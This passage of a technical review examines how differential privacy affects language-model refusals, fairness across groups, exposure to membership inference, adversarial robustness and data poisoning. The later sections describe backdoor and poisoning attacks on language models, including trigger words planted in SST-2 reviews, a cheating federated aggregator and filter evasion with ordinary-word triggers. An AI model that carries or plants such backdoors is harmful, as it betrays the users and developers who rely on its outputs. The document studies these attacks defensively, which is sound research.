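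The largest change in the bias scores, a rise from 0.537 to 0.720, may reflect the same permissiveness, because requests for biased content also test refusal. Agreement with stereotypes was slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning but lower than in plain Llama 2, and recognition of stereotypes hardly changed. None of these scores measures whether the model is less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

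The researchers left out privacy scores for models that developers had modified for privacy, but an earlier benchmark had tested the one trained with differential privacy (DP). DP reduced the success rate of data extraction attacks from 24.2% to 3.2%, and a simple membership inference attack was right 50.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Toxicity fell by the same amount with and without DP, probably because both models picked up the formal style of court judgments, so the private model clearly learned something from the data.

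The 2025 version of the results reported a relative increase of 45% for harmful requests, but the scores in the revised version give an increase of 17%. The earlier version also appears to have swapped two of the bias scores, since it reported a 20% rise in failures to recognise stereotypes and almost no change in agreement with them.

### How large a difference has to be

Repeating a test on the same two models shows whether they differ, but not whether DP caused the difference, because two ordinary training runs can also differ by a lot. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the Llama model answered ranged from 73% to 82%.

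A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation, the difference between one private run and one ordinary run would have to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. With five runs of each, about five points would be enough. In the court-records experiment, the 12-point difference on harmful requests just exceeds the 11-point threshold, but the six-point difference on harmless ones does not. These thresholds are rough because Fraser and colleagues used different models and a different test, and the random noise in DP-SGD could make private runs vary more.

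Different test settings can also make equally safe models score differently. When Fraser and colleagues made the Llama models' output more random, average harmful compliance rose every time, but Mistral showed no clear effect. A private model and its baseline therefore need the same sampling temperature, questions and judge.

Even a reliable result for one model might not apply to another. The researchers who tested the court-records model also applied one unlearning method, called negative preference optimisation, to three newer chatbots:

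| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19% | 16% |

The method made one model more likely to answer harmful requests and the other two less likely. If differential privacy has similarly mixed effects, results from a single version of Llama 2 could easily be misleading about other models.

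### Teaching a model to withhold personal details

Another approach is to use preference data to teach a model not to reveal personal details. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether this makes a model less harmless. They trained two small Gemma models with DPO on 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's HH data, plus varying numbers of privacy pairs about invented identifiers. In each privacy pair, the preferred answer withheld the identifier and the rejected answer revealed it.

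The table shows how often the trained models gave the preferred answer a higher average probability per token than the rejected one. Each test used 150 new pairs, and the figures are averages over five training runs for the 270-million-parameter model and three for the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Privacy pairs added | Harmlessness, 270M | Harmlessness, 2B | Helpfulness, 270M | Helpfulness, 2B |
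| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46.1% | 44.4% | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| 269 | 44.1% | 43.1% | 58.0% | 61.6% |
| 538 | 43.6% | 43.1% | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| 1,076 | 42.7% | 48.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% |

In the smaller model, harmlessness fell steadily as the number of privacy pairs grew, but the total drop was only about five of the 150 test pairs. In the larger model, it dipped slightly and then rose. That rise may be chance, because scores from the three runs with the most privacy pairs had a standard deviation of seven points. Every harmlessness score was below 50%, meaning the models assigned a higher probability to the rejected answer in more than half of the test pairs.

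Even that drop may have happened because the model got less harmlessness training, not because the added pairs were about privacy. Every run had 100 training steps, however many pairs were available, and the larger model was trained on at most 100 different pairs per run. If the steps sampled all pairs equally, about half of them used harmlessness examples when there were no privacy pairs, but only about a quarter did when there were 1,076. Yang and colleagues could have checked this explanation by adding 1,076 pairs on an unrelated topic instead.

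The models trained on privacy pairs gave the invented identifiers a lower probability than the baseline did, but this does not show that they memorised less, because the baseline had never seen the identifiers. DPO lowered their probability because the rejected answers contained them. In the larger model, the AUC of a membership inference attack on the training pairs fell from 0.80 to about 0.6, though not for every kind of pair. Yang and colleagues state that the method gives no formal privacy guarantee. It trains the model to withhold certain details, whereas PrivDPO and the other private DPO methods limit what a model can reveal about its preference data.

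Fine-tuning can also easily make an assistant less discreet. Goel and colleagues wrote two sets of office-assistant conversations with equally useful answers and no privacy violations. In one set, the assistant asked permission before looking through a user's emails or files, and in the other it decided for itself what to use. Training on the second set reduced accuracy on a test of discretion by an average of 70% relative to the starting level, compared with less than 1.5% for the first. A developer who fine-tunes a model with DP on conversations like those in the second set might still end up with an indiscreet assistant, because DP limits the influence of each example and thousands of examples share the habit.

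### Correlations across 121 models

If privacy and refusals were closely linked, models' scores on the two should correlate. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine scores. The privacy score correlated only weakly with most of the others. The correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that privacy is nearly independent of other kinds of trustworthiness and that standard safety training doesn't address it.

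The main exception matters most here. Privacy had a correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment, which largely measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids toxic output. Some of this may come from overlap between the tests. The privacy score combines four of them:

- whether the model reveals email addresses from the Enron company's archive
- whether it fills in names, dates and places from human-rights cases
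- whether it refuses to disclose things like bank details and home addresses
- whether it agrees with people about when sharing information is appropriate

The third is a refusal test, so a model that refuses readily tends to do well on both scores. The fourth measures discretion rather than protection of the training data.

Correlations like these can't isolate the effect of private training. None of the models in the main results is known to have been trained with DP, and they differ in size, data and safety training. A developer who filters personal data carefully may also put more work into refusals, which would produce a positive correlation even if filtering had no effect on refusals. Larger models tend to memorise more, which would lower their privacy scores, but they may also be better at recognising harmful requests. These influences could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero.

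Comparing successive versions from one company only partly solves the problem. Deniz and colleagues report that privacy fell in five of seven such comparisons, with the largest drop, 21.7 points, between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But the model they tested as GPT-5 was GPT-5 mini, while their GPT-4o was the full model. The drop could reflect the model's size or post-training as easily as anything OpenAI did with personal data.

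The same results are more useful for studying refusal calibration in ordinary models. Models that refused harmful requests more reliably also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but the link was weak. The correlation between safety alignment and willingness to answer harmless requests was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3 on safety alignment but only 67.2 on answering harmless requests, while GPT-4o scored 97.5 and 94.4. Differences between developers' safety training can therefore be very large and could easily hide a moderate effect of DP in any comparison of unrelated models.

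### Public safety training for private models

VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but Google released it without instruction training, the stage in which chatbots learn to follow requests and to decline some of them. The released model therefore has no trained refusals to measure, the same weakness as in the court-records comparison. An instruction-tuned version would be the obvious model for studying refusals after private pretraining, but no refusal tests of one appear to have been published.

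Researchers could train VaultGemma and an ordinary model of similar ability on the same public instruction and safety examples, which would not weaken VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. If VaultGemma needed many more examples to learn the same refusals, private pretraining would have made safety training harder.

Rare knowledge could affect the results of such a test. A model may have to recognise an obscure chemical name to refuse a request for the ingredients of a nerve agent, and privately pretrained models tend not to learn such facts. A private model might therefore answer more dangerous requests. It would also have learned less about how to carry them out, so even if it answered more of them, its answers would not necessarily be more dangerous. A test would have to check the quality of the instructions as well as whether the model gave any.

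After private fine-tuning, developers can train the model on public examples of good refusals without adding noise, which may restore refusals that the private stage eroded. A shortage of safety examples is then a serious problem mainly when the examples themselves are private, such as a hospital's records of dangerous answers that its patients received. The model still needs testing on both harmful and harmless requests after this extra stage, because too many refusal examples could make it overcautious.

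## Comparisons of accuracy and bias across groups

An average score can hide a loss that falls mainly on one group of people. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) was the first paper to show that DP-SGD lowers accuracy most for groups with little training data. Its models were far smaller than today's, and researchers still disagree about how much of the disparity comes from privacy itself and how much from poor tuning.

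Their most detailed experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The team cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. With both, at ε = 6.23, the network recognised only 77% of 8s but still 98% of 2s. The team chose 8 because the ordinary model missed it most often, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

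### Why small groups lose more

Clipping biases each update towards the groups that the model already fits well. Suppose 90 examples each push a parameter up with a gradient of 1, and ten examples from a badly fitted group each push it down with a gradient of 10. Without clipping, the parameter moves down, because the downward gradients total 100 and the upward ones 90. If every gradient is clipped to 1, the downward total falls to 10 and the parameter moves up. In ordinary training, large gradients correct the model's errors on a neglected group, and clipping removes most of that effect. After 60 passes over the MNIST data, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits, and the clipping limit was 1. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) calls this uneven clipping the main source of the disparity.

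Noise hurts small groups because it is the same size for every group, but a small group has fewer records to average it out. By Watson's formula, the noise in a group's average is proportional to 1/(εnp), where n is the number of people in the data and p is the group's share of them. The table applies this formula to a group that makes up 1% of a dataset of 100,000 people. The developer wants to publish the share of people who answered "yes" to a question, and the true share is 50%. Errors are in percentage points.

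| | Everyone (100,000) | The 1% group (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling error | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Privacy noise, ε = 1 for this one question | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| Privacy noise, ε = 1 split over 100 questions | 0.14 | 14 |

The noise is 100 times larger for the small group in both rows, but when the privacy budget covers a single question, it is still well below the sampling error. The noise becomes a problem when one budget has to cover many numbers. DP-SGD uses its budget more efficiently than an even split would, but it releases a noisy value for every parameter at every step.

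In the MNIST experiment, a batch of 256 contained about two 8s and 28 of each common digit. After clipping, the 8s' combined contribution to the update had a length of at most 2.3, while the noise vector had a length of about 525, more than 200 times as long. The noise was about 19 times as long as the largest possible contribution from the 2s, one of the common digits. Without clipping, the 8s' gradients were much larger relative to the noise, so noise alone did little harm.

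Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived a bound in which the two effects multiply. For a small image classifier, the part of a group's error that comes from privacy is at most proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · F).

Here γ is the group's share of the data, Λ measures how much of its gradient remains after clipping, and F is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise. Halving any two of these makes the limit four times as high. Since this is an upper bound for a very simple model of images, it can't be used to predict how large a real gap will be. It implies that unusual members of a large group can lose accuracy too, which is consistent with the long-tail theorem. Xu and Chen also found that public pretraining helps less when the public data differs more from the private data.

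A group's size alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses under private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) reports that private training on unbalanced MNIST data reduced accuracy by 7 points on the common digits and 68 on the rare one. But on Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, men lost more accuracy than women although they were the majority. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a private model trained on wildlife photographs did well on reptiles despite having few pictures of them.

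### Does better tuning close the gap?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier studies had reused settings chosen for ordinary training. They compared groups by AUC rather than accuracy. AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They concluded that DP-SGD need not make a model less fair if the developer tunes the model for private training.

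*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed those results and found much weaker support for the claim. Only two of the five datasets had shown a significantly wider AUC gap under untuned private training. Tuning removed the gap in one of them but not the other.

They then ran their own tests on six datasets at ε = 5, with small networks and five training runs per setting. They gave one private model the ordinary model's best settings, except for the clipping limit, and tuned a second private model separately. The table shows the accuracy gap between two groups in percentage points.

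| Dataset and task | Groups | Ordinary | Private, ordinary settings | Private, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | Men, women | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| LSAC (passing the bar exam) | Men, women | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Compas (re-arrest) | Men, women | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| ACSEmployment (having a job) | With and without difficulty seeing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA (male or female face) | With and without glasses | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
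| MNIST (digits) | 2s and rare 8s | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

(The paper prints 9.2 for the tuned LSAC model, almost certainly a misprint for 0.9, since it also marks the result as an improvement.)

After tuning, the extra disparity remains large on MNIST, moderate on CelebA and about half a point on Adult, but it disappears on Compas. With ordinary settings, the private model was right only 55% of the time on Compas, and always giving the more common answer would score 52%, so the wide gap came from a model that had barely learned the task. The groups with the largest remaining gaps are small. People wearing glasses make up 7% of CelebA, and 8s make up about 1% of the MNIST data. But people with difficulty seeing make up only 2% of ACSEmployment, and neither private model in the table has a wider accuracy gap there than the non-private model. Private training did widen that gap with most of the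 other settings the team tried, and it reached 8.8 points with the worst clipping limit.

The apparent effect on bias also depends on the measure. On ACSEmployment, the gap in AUC-PR, a score for how well a model picks out the positive cases, rose from 28.8 points to 33.1 even with tuning. On Compas, the least useful model, a badly tuned private one, looked the fairest when measured by the difference in predicted re-arrest rates between men and women. That difference fell from 26 points to 5, apparently because the model gave almost everyone the same answer.

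Demelius and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of settings on the smaller datasets, but only two batch sizes, 256 and 512. Both are small for private training, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that larger batches narrowed the gap on MNIST, though at a higher ε. Some of the remaining disparity may therefore be due to incomplete tuning. The study does show that a fairly thorough search of the usual settings can't be relied on to remove the disparity. The more accurate private models generally had smaller gaps, so developers who tune for accuracy will usually improve fairness too.

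### Text models

The early evidence on text is often cited but weak. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a classifier to label tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models, at ε = 3.87 and 8.99, learned to classify the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the African-American English ones. However, private training was so slow that the team had simplified the task by adding a special emoji to 90% of the tweets, chosen according to each tweet's sentiment and dialect. The experiment therefore largely tested how well a private model learns a rare emoji, and it provides little evidence about dialect.

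In their other text experiment, models predicted the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private and ordinary models had almost the same overall accuracy, about 18%, but the private one used fewer different words. Compared with the ordinary model, it was less accurate for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for those with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with tiny ones. That last group mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the team had replaced with a single placeholder that was easy to predict. The paper describes a greater loss of accuracy for users with bigger vocabularies, which these figures only partly support.

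Demelius and colleagues report that, in a 2022 study by Hansen and colleagues, DP-SGD widened the gap between groups on two text datasets, measured by F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as finding that DP sometimes narrowed the gap when the developer also used a training method designed to protect the worst-served group. This may be because such methods tend to overfit small groups, and clipping and noise limit overfitting. If so, the effect of DP on fairness depends partly on which other training methods the developer uses.

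Suleymanov and colleagues also cite work by Bullwinkel and colleagues in which private synthetic data often made results less fair for minority groups, even when overall accuracy held up. Private synthetic text is worth checking for the same problem, since a generator that loses rare facts, as in ContinuousBench, might also lose the vocabulary of a small community.

All these results concern unequal accuracy, which is a different problem from stereotyped output. A model can misread tweets in African-American English without writing anything demeaning about its speakers, and a model that is equally accurate for men and women can still make every nurse in its stories a woman.

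Differential privacy gives little reason to expect fewer stereotypes, because it limits what a model learns from any one record, and a stereotype is a pattern shared by thousands of records. Clipping might exaggerate such patterns. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier calibration example, a model trained on text in which 83% of nurses are women could write stories in which about 98% of nurses are women. But a private model also learns less from its fine-tuning data, so it might pick up fewer new stereotypes and mostly keep those of the public base model.

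The stereotype scores of the court-records model come from a single pair of models, so they don't settle this. A better test would compare several private and ordinary models trained on the same data, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

### Unequal privacy

Privacy protection can also differ between groups. A privacy budget sets the same limit for every record on what an attacker can learn, but some records come closer to that limit than others. Small groups tend to be the most exposed. In Suleymanov and colleagues' rough explanation for ordinary training, one record's effect on the model's answers about its group is inversely proportional to the group's size. Leaving out one person from a group of 100 changes those answers about ten times as much as leaving out one from a group of 1,000, so an attacker can detect the change more easily. In their tests on tables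 of personal data, the smallest groups were consistently the easiest to attack.

Private training usually brought the attacks close to guessing for every group, but at a very uneven cost in accuracy. One test used a private version of random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, on records of bank customers. The customers had either a common outcome or a rarer, favourable one:

| Customers | Change in accuracy, common outcome | Change in accuracy, rarer outcome |
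| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | +4 points | −40 points |
| 25 and over | +2 points | −35 points |

The private model had shifted heavily towards predicting the common outcome, and this hurt both age groups. An audit that compared only young and old customers would have missed most of the damage. Suleymanov and colleagues report the same general pattern for neural networks trained with DP-SGD. They also warn that fairness scores often improved under DP because results got worse for the better-served groups.

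Some people may lose both accuracy and privacy. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five training variants on one under-represented group in the Compas dataset. Most of the variants included a method for improving fairness. Attacks on this group did measurably better than guessing against four of the five variants at ε = 3 and against all five at ε = 5. Accuracy for the group fell by up to 49 points.

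Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025; a different Yang) measured the inequality more precisely in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* by training hundreds of models with different records left out. For each record, they calculated the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect attack. They also tested a version of DP-SGD that clips gradients harder for groups with more influence on the updates relative to their size. The first three columns of numbers give the difference in advantage between the most and least exposed groups. The private models have ε = 10.

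| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with group clipping | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, group clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Law (law students) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |

DP-SGD reduced the inequality by 28% to 36%, and group clipping reduced it further, with a loss of about two points of accuracy on images and almost none on tables. But the differences were small to begin with. An advantage of 4.92 corresponds to only about 2.5 points in the attacker's success rate. The result also depends on the attack. When measured with two older attacks, which set their thresholds for many records at once, inequality on MNIST was slightly higher with DP-SGD than without it.

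A strict privacy budget prevents large differences between groups in how often an attacker succeeds. At ε = 0.5, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right about any person at most 62% of the time, so success rates for two groups can differ by at most 12 points. At ε = 10, the guarantee hardly limits the difference.

### What it costs to equalise

Equal accuracy and equal privacy across groups can require opposite changes to the clipping limit. Xu, Du and Wu set a higher limit for groups whose gradients would otherwise lose the most to clipping, to make accuracy more equal. Yang and colleagues lower the limit for groups with the most influence, to make privacy more equal. A small group that the model fits poorly could meet both criteria. Yang and colleagues report that their method did not make accuracy or other outcomes less equal, but it did not correct the inequality that DP-SGD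 had caused.

Cresswell describes a similar conflict in fairness training generally. Such training gives small groups more influence on the model, so the model memorises their records more strongly and attackers can identify them more easily. Leaving the most exposed group out of the data doesn't solve this, because another group then becomes the most exposed. Filters that happen to remove text by minorities raise the same concern.

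Another remedy is to sample records from small groups more often. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) found that this reduced disparities on every dataset at the same ε, but overall accuracy on CelebA fell by about 8 points for ε between 2 and 12. The paper calls the general effect on accuracy mild, which seems inconsistent with that drop. Sampling people in small groups more often also reveals more about them, so a developer has to add more noise to give them the same guarantee.

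Equalising a model's decisions can reduce accuracy much less. Watson reproduces an experiment on Adult at ε = 0.1, in which a private network predicted high incomes for the two groups at rates 13.6 percentage points apart. Adding a penalty for unequal rates cut the difference to 4.8 points and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 83.0%. But equal rates are easier to achieve than equal accuracy. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has equal rates and is right about 75% of the time.

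Changing the private algorithm may avoid some of these disparities. DPSGD-Global-Adapt shrinks all gradients by the same factor, so large ones keep their relative influence. In tests by Demelius and colleagues, it reduced the gap after tuning from 36.3 to 25.6 points on MNIST and from 9.3 to 8.0 on CelebA, and overall accuracy rose slightly. It made little difference to fairness on most of the tabular datasets. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the private data, then trains a final model on their noisy votes. A 2023 survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, also titled *SoK*, reports that PATE caused smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels.

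DPSGD-Global-Adapt also has the practical advantage of not needing group labels, which group-specific clipping and sampling require for every record. To use those methods, a developer may have to collect data on race, sex or disability that data minimisation would otherwise exclude.

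## Tests of robustness to hostile inputs and corrupted data

Papers often use "robustness" for three different problems, and private training affects each one differently. In the case of a spam filter, a spammer might alter a message to get it past the filter, or plant mislabelled messages in the filter's training data. The filter can also fail without any attack, when people start sending a new kind of email. Of the three, DP gives a mathematical guarantee only against planted records, and only when there are few of them.

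### Altered inputs

Most research on altered inputs uses small image classifiers. The attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the model gives a different answer. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small network on the MNIST digits, once without DP and once with it, at an ε below 5. The ordinary network classified 99.1% of unaltered digits correctly, and the private one 96.5%. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range, those figures fell to 80.4% and 60.9%, widening the gap from 2.6 points to 19.5.

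Strangely, some private networks with a high clipping limit seemed to resist a simpler attack better as the limit rose. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that such resistance is probably an illusion. Attacks of this kind use the model's gradients to work out which pixels to change, and private training with these settings can leave many gradients at zero and others extremely large, which gives the attacker little to work with. When the team switched to an attack that needs only the model's answers, it fooled one of the seemingly resistant networks 98% of the time and the ordinary network 19% of the time. (Cresswell's position paper cites similar figures from this study, 19% and 95%, as success rates for membership inference. They actually measure how often altered images fooled the models.)

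The same study may help explain why later work disagreed. The table shows how much change to the images was needed to fool each network every time, so a higher number means a more robust network.

| Training | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| DP, clipping limit 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| DP, clipping limit 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| DP, clipping limit 5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
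| DP, clipping limit 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

All the private rows have the same ε because DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping limit. The second network goes from more robust than the ordinary one to far less robust with no change in privacy. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so raising the limit from 1 to 10 also multiplied the noise in every update by ten.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, tested the effect of tuning directly. They took a network pretrained on public images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, at ε = 2. These are the accuracy figures when the attack could change each pixel by up to 1.6% of its range:

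| Settings | Private, unaltered | Private, altered | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 94.6% | 16.0% |
| Tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| Trained on altered images | 90.5% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 83.1% |

The private model is less robust than the ordinary one in the first row and more robust in the second. In the third row, where both models had training meant to make them robust, the ordinary model is ahead again. Under a weaker attack, lowering only the learning rate, from 1/2 to 1/64, raised the private model's accuracy on altered images from 27% to 81% and reduced its accuracy on unaltered ones by about three points. The ordinary model's robustness also varied widely with its learning rate, so the noise added for privacy can't be the whole explanation.

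The results are less clear when a developer trains every layer. Bu and Zhang did this on photographs of faces, without tuning for robustness, and almost all their networks, private or not, fell to 2% accuracy or less when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.8%. They describe the private networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones, if not more so. But under an attack that limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel, the ordinary version of one network scored 67% and the private versions 47% to 57%. DP doesn't seem to make a model fragile by itself, but tuning a private model only for accuracy may well leave it fragile.

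### Planted training records

The guarantee is more directly useful against planted records, because limiting what a model can learn from one person's record also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting one. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) quantifies this limit. Let the attacker's loss be any non-negative number that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, such as the share of the attacker's spam that a filter still catches. Let J be the average of this loss over the randomness of training.

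1. Pick any level of cost. By the definition of DP with δ = 0, changing one record can reduce the probability that the cost exceeds this level by a factor of at most e^ε.
2. Adding up these probabilities over all levels gives the average cost, so J can also fall by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. Changing k records, one after another, can therefore reduce J by a factor of at most e^(kε).

An attacker must plant at least ln(10)/ε records to cut his cost function to a tenth of its original value, which means at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8. The protection is weaker when δ is above zero, and enough planted records might then reduce the cost function to zero.

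A common goal is a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the model would give that answer 1% of the time anyway. By the same reasoning, these are the highest success rates that the guarantee allows, with δ negligible:

| Planted records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | over 99% |
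| 4 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 55% | over 99% |
| 10 | 2.7% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40 | 55% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the privacy unit is a user, 40 planted emails from one account count as a single record, but an attacker can open more accounts.

A developer can turn the limit into a guarantee by training many private models and taking a majority vote. If 99% of such models would classify an image correctly, an attacker who plants three records at ε = 1, or 39 at ε = 0.1, cannot change the majority. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter guarantees by using the whole curve of ε and δ values that an algorithm satisfies, and extends them to attackers who also alter the test image. Its experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training enough large language models for such a vote would be very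 expensive.

Actual attacks do much less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Ma and colleagues attacked simple private models and found that changing 10 of 317 records at ε = 0.1 had little effect. They had to change more records to do real damage, as when changing 100 of 1,598 wine records at ε = 1 pushed the model's rating of a poor wine towards the top of the scale. They couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or their attacks were weak.

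### A backdoor in a language model

The best evidence on language models comes from *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025). They added a meaningless trigger word to some of the 67,349 training reviews in SST-2, a set of film reviews, and gave those reviews the attacker's chosen label. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA to classify the reviews, running each version five times. The table shows how often the trigger worked on new reviews.

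| Planted reviews | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP stopped an attack with 67 planted reviews that almost always succeeded without it, but made almost no difference when there were 3,367. Accuracy on clean reviews was about 96% without privacy, 94% at ε = 8 and 88% to 90% at ε = 1. The lowest attack success rates may slightly overstate the private models' robustness. At ε = 1 the model misclassified about 10% of clean reviews, yet when the attack failed it gave the attacker's label to only 1% or 2% of reviews with the trigger, so either its errors must have been skewed towards the other label or the trigger word itself must have made that label more likely.

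Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound, but only its general shape does. At ε = 8, the bound allows an attack to succeed with a single planted review, yet 67 still failed. The bound also depends heavily on ε, while the results at ε = 1 and ε = 8 are nearly the same. Clipping and noise probably explain the pattern better, by keeping the model from learning rare patterns, as they did with the facts in ContinuousBench. The threshold on that benchmark's news corpus was about three articles in a thousand, which fits reasonably well with a backdoor that fails at one in a thousand and half works at ten. Waheed and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of smaller models that attributes the protection to clipping alone.

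This makes DP an unreliable defence, since its strength depends on the attacker planting few enough records. In the same study, a filter that deletes words a language model scores as out of place did better. It kept the trigger's success rate at 7% to 8% however many reviews the team had planted, and lowered accuracy by about two points. A trigger made of ordinary words might get past such a filter. DP can also increase the damage, as in work cited by Waheed and colleagues where poisoning harmed private models more than ordinary ones because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records.

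DP gives no guarantee against someone who controls the training process. In federated training, many organisations train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server, which combines them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested an attack in which the server plants a backdoor in language models that answer questions. Clipping the updates and adding light noise made it harder for the server to reconstruct the data it needed for the attack, but did not remove the backdoor. Even without an attack, the noise cut the average score for the models' answers from 7.7 to 3.7. According to the paper, this noise was too light to count as a practical DP defence, so the experiment shows how much noise lowers answer quality more clearly than it shows the limits of DP.

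### Changed conditions

Private training has one real advantage for predicting how a model will behave in use. *What You See is What You Get* proves that anything a developer can measure on a scale from 0 to 1, such as accuracy, calibration or the error rate on altered inputs, has nearly the same average on the training data as on new data from the same source. The largest possible difference is

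(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Differentially private training limits the difference between a model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones, because a larger difference would help an attacker guess which records were in the training data. If a model were 90% accurate on its training records and 50% accurate on new ones, for example, a correct answer would suggest that the record was in the training data. With δ negligible, the difference can be at most 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24 at ε = 0.5, 46 at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2. These limits apply when ε is defined by replacing a record, and they are looser when it is defined by adding or removing one. At the privacy budgets most developers use, the guarantee is therefore very weak, though the actual difference can be much smaller. On photographs of faces, the gap between training and test accuracy for the worst-served group shrank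 as privacy got stronger.

Noise can improve robustness even without a privacy guarantee. Networks trained on altered images often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. In the same paper, this gap was about 30 points on CIFAR-10, and adding noise to the gradients, without clipping, reduced it to less than 10. A small amount of noise also improved robustness on new images, about as much as stopping training early did, but more noise reduced it.

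The theorem doesn't cover data from a different source. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own notes and then lends it to a clinic where doctors use different abbreviations. The theorem concerns the gap between the model's performance on the training notes and on other notes from the same hospital, so that gap could be zero and the model could still fail at the clinic. A small gap also doesn't mean good performance, because a model that is equally bad on old and new notes has no gap.

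Tursynbek and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 31 kinds of damaged image, such as blurred, rotated or foggy digits. The damage widened the average accuracy gap between the ordinary and private networks from 2.6 points to 16. On brightened digits, the ordinary network was right 97% of the time and the private one 28%. Brightness, fog, frost and snow account for nearly half of the total gap, and the median gap was about seven points, so the average makes the problem look more general than it was. Both networks also used the same learning rate and batch size, so better tuning for privacy might have helped. No similar matched test of a large language model under changed conditions appears to have been published.

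### Prompts that seek harmful answers

There also appears to be no matched test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's refusals) on a language model trained with DP. The closest is the court-records comparison in *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), but it mainly used plain harmful requests, and its models probably had few trained refusals for a jailbreak to defeat.

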